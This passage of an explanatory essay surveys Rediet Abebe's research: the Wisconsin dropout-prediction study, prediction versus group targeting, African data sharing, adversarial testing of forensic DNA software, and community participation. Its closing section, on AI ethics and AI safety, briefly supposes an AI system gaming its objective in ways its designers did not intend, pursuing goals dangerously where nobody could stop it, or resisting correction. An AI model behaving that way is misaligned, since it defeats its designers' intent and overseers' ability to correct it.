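Since then Abebe has studied the more basic question of whether predicting each person's risk gets help to the right people at all. The main evidence is from Wisconsin, where the state education department launched a Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil to estimate their chance of graduating from high school on time, then labelled them low, moderate or high risk.

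In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023), Abebe and three co-authors examined a system that predicts whether students will graduate on time, using data on about 215,000 students. The system sorted students fairly well: nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. It was less good at ranking students of different races. Among students who really had an 80% chance of graduating, white students got a score of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.6, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have helped the white students first.

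To test whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students just below the system's cut-off with students just above it. The two groups were almost identical, except that students below the cut-off were labelled high-risk and therefore had priority for help. The label appeared to raise on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the system may have helped quite a lot or not at all.

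The researchers then compared a model trained on all their data with a much simpler one trained only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. They used each model to select the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk, roughly the share that Wisconsin labelled high risk. Of the students selected using individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected using only school and district data. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference is irrelevant. If help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points, anyone whose chance is below 95% should get the full increase, so both groups would benefit equally.

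This is the weakest step in the argument. Help can only change the result for students who would otherwise not have graduated on time. Of every 100 students the individual model selects, 39 are in this position, compared with 32 for the school model. If tutoring enables the same fraction of these students to graduate on time in either group, individual targeting helps about a fifth more of them. But the school model's group might respond better, since its members had higher test scores and attendance. The cut-off study doesn't show which is true because it measured the effect only on students near the cut-off. The school method also misses struggling students in good schools, as the researchers acknowledge.

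The case for spending money on schools doesn't depend entirely on that step. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. Knowing this, the state can hire teachers or improve buildings at those schools, which it can't do for individual students. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same pattern in places such as New York City, where schools and neighbourhoods may be organised differently.

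The department maintained that the predictions could lead to "critical interventions". But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and did not systematically collect data on what schools did. The system ran until 2023. Some former students objected to the labels. Kennise Perry, who had attended Milwaukee's public schools, said in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that calling children high risk meant "you're not even giving them a chance".

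Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) turned the Wisconsin lesson into a general model in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*. A planner can pay to predict everyone's needs and then help the worst-off individuals, or skip prediction and help the worst-off schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods. In the simplest version, everyone in a chosen school gets help, and help given to those already doing well is wasted.

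Suppose half of all students are doing well, and the budget covers a tenth of students. If the share doing well ranges evenly from 10% in the worst school to 90% in the best, it averages about 14% in the worst tenth of schools. Helping everyone there wastes 14% of the money, so even a perfect prediction is worth buying only if it costs less than 14% of the budget. If schools range only from 40% to 60%, the waste is 41%, and prediction is much more worthwhile. A bigger budget also favours prediction, because the planner must also help schools with fewer students in need. With enough money for half of all students, the waste in the more unequal case rises from 14% to 30%.

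The price of prediction matters a lot here. If perfect predictions were free, targeting individuals could never do worse in this version of the model. A state that already keeps detailed school records may pay very little for another risk score, so high inequality alone doesn't settle whether it should target individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends the model to cases where privacy and other constraints limit the data. It also cites several studies that found benefits from predictive targeting, so the question is still open.

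Waiting for more accurate predictions can also mean helping people too late. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models a planner who learns more about people each period while some of them drop out of school or lose their homes. If 100 tenants have a 50% yearly risk of eviction and another 100 have a 5% risk, about 25 of the first group and 90 of the second will still be in their homes after two years. The planner will know more about each remaining tenant, but most of the people who needed help, and who were easiest to identify, will already have been evicted.

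So a planner's ranking of the people who remain can get worse even as each prediction gets better. The benefit of another observation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* observations, while the damage from departures grows with the inequality in people's risks. Shirali and colleagues show that high inequality or a large budget favours acting earlier. Their model treats failure as permanent, which fits some problems better than others. For example, a tenant who loses a home can be rehoused, though probably at greater expense.

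### Does the focus on technology hide economic causes?

Sebastian Benthall made a pointed version of this charge in two 2018 blog posts, which Abebe and colleagues discuss in their paper on the four roles. Benthall thought that many debates about technology are really about capitalism, and that people avoid saying so because novelty gets more attention. In his view, talk of "AI ethics" is an awkward way of talking about the rise of companies such as Google and Amazon. By concentrating on engineers and their products, it acts as "a moral smokescreen" and keeps questions about institutions and political economy out of the debate.

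Abebe and her co-authors concede much of this, but they reply that technology can also strengthen particular social arrangements, so criticizing it isn't always a distraction. Content moderation, for instance, requires people to review huge amounts of violent material quickly, which encourages companies to use low-paid workers with little support. Low-paid work existed long before the internet, but the technology creates new demand for it.

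That explains why technology deserves some of the blame, but not whether attention to technology leads people to consider the economics. The paper's best evidence that it does is a footnote about Los Angeles, where the system for ranking homeless people contributed to a 2016 strategy report. Funding for low-income housing and homelessness services then increased. This is one case, and the funding might have increased anyway.

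The Wisconsin study answers Benthall better than anything in the 2020 paper does. It is a technical analysis of an algorithm, but it concludes that the main obstacle to higher graduation rates is a lack of effective help, in a state where poor students are concentrated in a few districts. The analysis therefore leads to an argument about school funding and segregation.

The objection still applies to much of the field. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact AI for Good* (2026), the computer scientist Abeba Birhane criticises companies and international organisations for using "AI for good" to treat complex political problems as technical ones. Abebe's view is similar. She told EFF that the pursuit of profit was at the root of much that goes wrong on the internet. She said that monopolies and regulation were "not technical questions", but that nothing computer scientists built would have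 a lasting effect until someone resolved them.

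## Who should set AI's research agenda, and how does Abebe's answer relate to AI safety?

Abebe thinks that the problems researchers choose depend a lot on who they are and whom they talk to. MIT Technology Review reported that she described "a disconnect between researchers and practitioners and communities" at the 2019 EmTech Digital conference. She said that people affected by algorithms need to be present to explain the issues they face, and so do social scientists and humanities scholars, who had been working on those issues since before she was born. She praised Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan, who designed tools for job seekers with few resources and consulted the likely users at length. She advised technologists to get uncomfortable, for instance by going to a talk on inequality in the sociology department.

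### Research reflects the people who do it

Abebe told EFF in 2022 that American universities with doctoral programmes in computer science had roughly 5,000 or more faculty. Fewer than 100 (under 2%) were Black, and fewer than 20 were Black women. She gave these rough figures in conversation, and they are now four years old. She said then that things were slightly improving. She compared the field with medical research, which has made few advances on health problems that affect Black and transgender people.

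In *Ethics of AI*, an episode of the podcast Radical Imagination, Abebe complained that universities set their admission and hiring criteria first, and think about diversity only when they see how few Black people got in. She said her most successful work was on problems that had affected her and her communities. She also asked what a field led by marginalized communities would build, and whether it would be the same things. Her answer included better ways to measure discrimination, and public assistance that deals with a person's housing, food and education together, since people often have problems in several of these areas at once and agencies tend to treat them separately.

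Abebe's answer contains two proposals, to change who becomes a researcher and to give affected people a say in research. The first doesn't guarantee the second, because a more diverse computer science faculty would still consist of professors, few of whom are facing eviction or waiting for trial. Abebe's evidence that a more diverse faculty would change what the field studies is mostly her own experience, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't show how large the change would be.

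### What Terrence Wilkerson objected to

Terrence Wilkerson, a father of four from the Bronx, gave a keynote at a Black in AI workshop. In 1998 police arrested him over a marijuana joint, put him in a lineup and charged him with two armed robberies he had not committed. A judge told him to choose between a sentence of one to three years and a trial that could have led to about 25 years. He was around 19, with none of his family in the courtroom, and he pleaded guilty.

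About two decades later, police arrested him for another robbery. A risk assessment tool used the old conviction to label him high risk, and the court set bail at $25,000. A jury later acquitted him.

Abebe told Radical Imagination that Wilkerson's objection to the process, and not only the outcome, had stayed with her. She recalled that he wanted to be judged "as a human by a human". Wilkerson objected to both in his own interview for the same episode. He asked "Who's programming these things?" and said the label made no sense to him because he had stayed out of trouble since 1998.

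Equal error rates wouldn't resolve the complaint about process, just as they wouldn't stop hiring software from demeaning applicants. But as Wilkerson tells it, human judgment had already failed him badly, through a lineup and a plea offer. The software then turned that mistake into a reason to hold him again.

### Who benefits from open data?

Abebe told EFF that making data public favours people like her, who have the skills and computing power to use it. In Ethiopia she had seen people pass around files containing personal details, with no agreement about who could use them. She also described cases in which the people who collected African data and the people it described had no rights over it and could not even buy it.

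For *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa* (2021), Abebe, Kingsley and colleagues interviewed ten African data experts about such problems. To protect the experts, the researchers turned the interviews into fictional cases, each built around a problem that came up in at least three interviews.

In one case, a European charity surveys a community about its water supply. It pays each person about $5, holds a few early meetings, shares household data with the government, and publishes predictions of which areas are at risk of disease. Many residents belong to marginalized ethnic groups, so even results without names can expose them. In another case, a researcher uses a foundation's two-year grant to collect genetic and business data from livestock farmers, then starts a company based on the data. The data ends up at a university in the foundation's home country.

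Abebe and colleagues argue that some people in Africa have good reasons to refuse to share data, though poor data sharing there is often blamed on a lack of training or equipment. In one case, farmers won't help a doctoral student study their soil because they fear that the government will use the results to claim their land, as an apartheid regime once did. Funding also affects who sets the agenda. According to a study they cite, foreign funders provide up to 90% of the money for health research in Zambia, which leaves Zambian researchers little room to negotiate.

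The paper recommends less pressure to open up data, clearer legal rules, and time for African researchers to use their data before anyone else gets it. Its fictional cases show how the harm happens, but not how often. Keeping data private also has drawbacks. One of the cases involves violence against women in a country whose government keeps no figures on it. Outsiders can also use African data well, as Microsoft did in the health-search study with Abebe.

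### Cross-examining software

Abebe has worked out her ideas about control in most detail for criminal trials. A defence lawyer can ask an eyewitness about their eyesight, but often can't examine a program in any comparable way. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), Abebe, Hardt and colleagues propose a test to fix this.

Their main example is software that analyses mixed DNA, such as a sample from a door handle that several people touched. The software estimates how much more likely the sample would be if the defendant had contributed to it than if a random stranger had. One such tool, STRmix, has been used in over 220,000 cases worldwide, according to its creator. In a well-known 2016 case, two leading programs gave different results for the same sample.

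Developers defend their tools with validation studies that are often far from independent. The chief executive of the company that makes a program called TrueAllele co-wrote seven of eight studies of it, and the eighth includes a thank-you to him for his guidance. Even an independent study may reveal little about a tool's accuracy for a particular defendant. If a tool analyzes 99% of DNA mixtures correctly and always gets the other 1% wrong, its average accuracy doesn't help someone whose sample is in the 1%.

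The proposed test, called robust adversarial testing, therefore lets the defence choose what to test. The defence picks a family *F* of sets of test samples, each of which resembles the sample in the case in some way. It also picks a check, such as a maximum error rate. Then:

tool *A* passes if check(*A*, *Q*) = Pass for every set *Q* in *F*

Suppose a developer tests a program on 1,000 samples. It gets 9 wrong out of the 900 that contain two people's DNA, and 20 wrong out of the 100 that contain five people's. The overall error rate is 2.9%, so the program would pass a 5% limit. If the sample in court contains five people's DNA, the defence can include the five-person samples as one of its sets. The program fails the 5% limit on that set because its error rate there is 20%.

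The hard part is deciding how closely the test samples must resemble the one in court. A review the paper cites lists more than 20 factors that affect these programs. Even 20 factors with two possible values each would give over a million combinations, and the public database the paper mentions has only several hundred mixed samples. So Abebe and colleagues suggest matching a few factors at a time. Taking 20 factors singly and in pairs gives 210 sets. But a lawyer who ran 210 tests and reported the worst result would probably find a failure by chance, even in a good program. The check would have to allow for this, and Abebe and colleagues leave such statistical details to whoever designs the check.

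It also leaves open what happens if the prosecution disputes the defence's choices. The rules of evidence offer some protection because they let a judge exclude irrelevant tests. If a relevant set is too small to give a reliable error rate, the program fails. That puts the burden on the people who want to use the program as evidence, which seems right when someone may go to prison.

None of this helps a defendant who can't get access to the program. Some developers claim their programs' workings are trade secrets. In one case, the maker of TrueAllele at first offered to let the defence read its source code only on an iPad, taking notes with pen and paper. Most public defenders also have no technical staff. The paper calls for courts to order disclosure under confidentiality rules, for scientists to write affidavits that any defender can file, and for governments to fund experts inside defenders'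 offices. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, Abebe's 2022 fellowship project was meant to produce a public platform covering thousands of tools, listing their known problems and providing affidavits ready to file.

### Decentralised control

Abebe criticises profit as the internet's main goal, but she told EFF that no single goal should replace it, because different communities need different things. She would prefer a more decentralised system in which no single entity affects billions of people, and she would start by giving more power to those who have the least.

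Her recent work on how platforms and opinions shape each other suggests one reason to worry about the size of AI platforms. *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, explains that these platforms let people influence others far outside their social circles, so a platform with billions of users can connect the opinions of people who will never meet.

Abebe didn't explain how a decentralised system would work. Splitting a large platform into a hundred local ones might do little for a community without money or computers, for the same reason that open data does little for it.

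### Does participation give people power?

If affected people should help set the agenda, someone has to decide who they are. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) propose a procedure for involving them in AI projects. They think communities should judge a project's benefit by whether it gives people more real opportunities to live in ways they value. Researchers would look for partners, often through charities and community groups, and try to include at least one person from every affected group. They would pay these people and keep consulting them until the project ends.

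Bondi and colleagues admit that finding the right representatives may be difficult. The head of a local charity may live very differently from the people it serves, and one member of a group can't speak for everyone when its members disagree.

Voting doesn't solve this, because a majority might support a polluting factory that would make life miserable for its neighbors. Bondi and colleagues prefer a moderated discussion in which participants look for decisions everyone can reasonably accept and give particular weight to the most vulnerable. If that fails, the researchers may have to end the project. Stopping is fine for research, where it is usually possible, but a court or a welfare office has to decide something even when people disagree.

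Their most important proposal is to give community representatives the power to end a project. In the fictional water survey, the charity held meetings, but nobody in the community could stop it from sharing their data. A veto would change that, although a few representatives could then block something that other people need.

Researchers also have reasons to avoid this work. An ordinary set of experiments for a paper may take a week, while testing a system in the real world may take months or years, and universities rarely give much credit for the extra time. One shortcut is to consult people once and automate the rest. For a food donation programme, researchers collected people's views on which food pantries should get donations, then used simulated voters to make later decisions. That saves everyone time, but it would not satisfy someone who, like Wilkerson, wants a human to consider their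 case.

Even real participation doesn't guarantee a just result. In their 2020 paper on the roles of computing, Abebe and colleagues point out that transparency and participation concern how people make rules but leave open what the rules should be. A town could debate bail algorithms thoroughly and still choose one that jails more people.

The forensic test avoids some of these problems because the affected person is clearly identified and the defence lawyer already has a duty to represent them. The lawyer also chooses the tests instead of only commenting on someone else's. It is much harder to find an equivalent for a whole community.

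### Between AI ethics and AI safety

Abebe's work belongs mostly to AI ethics, and she does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic AI risk. But some of her concerns are close to those of AI safety researchers. The employers in the 2020 paper who aim for the 80% threshold illustrate Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Safety researchers worry that an AI system will similarly score well on its objective in ways its designers did not want.

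Suppose a company builds a system to maximize the time people spend on its app. A safety researcher might ask whether the system will pursue this goal in dangerous ways, and whether anyone could stop it. Abebe would also ask why the company gets to choose the goal. These questions need separate answers, because a perfectly obedient system can serve a bad goal, and a system can behave dangerously even when a community chose its goal fairly.

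Some critics of AI safety think that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Abebe comes closest to this view in a footnote in the 2020 paper, which suggests that fear of robots taking jobs may draw attention away from insecure work and a weakened safety net. That argument is about unemployment, and someone could accept it and still take the risk of extinction seriously.

Other people make the broader argument. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction from a rogue AI extremely unlikely, because of physical limits and because researchers would have many chances to intervene. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argue in an essay, summarized in MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, that the danger comes from the people in a position to control AI. Abebe, who did not co-write the essay, raises a similar question about who chooses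 the objective.

The case for working on extreme risks rests on how much is at stake. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts that an open letter two months earlier asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Extinction would kill the poor and marginalized along with everyone else, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

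Abebe's method starts with people who can describe what an algorithm has done to them. It is not well suited to studying a loss of control over AI, because nobody has yet experienced one, and someone has to study that possibility before it harms anyone.

Some researchers want to stop treating the two agendas as rivals. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that equating safety with preventing extinction excludes researchers who have other motives, misleads the public about the field, and makes people who doubt the extreme scenarios resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was errors caused by noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI system would let people correct it. By this broad definition,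 Abebe's test for forensic software is AI safety research, since it measures how a program performs on difficult samples.

The review shows that plenty of safety research can be done without taking a view about extinction, but it doesn't show how safety researchers divide their time today. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran their search in November 2023 and left out online forums and much of the unpublished research in which people discuss extreme risks. Searching for words such as "robust" would also have brought in a lot of ordinary engineering.

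There is some cooperation in practice. The senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include Narayanan and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could cause human extinction.

The two sides may find it harder to agree about who should control powerful AI. If a model could help someone build a weapon, letting only a few companies run it might be safer, but it would also give those companies the kind of power that Abebe wants to break up. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), with co-authors from Google DeepMind, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, addresses openness and safety together. Abebe's preference for decentralised control came up in a conversation about the internet, where spreading power doesn't usually mean spreading the means to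 build weapons.
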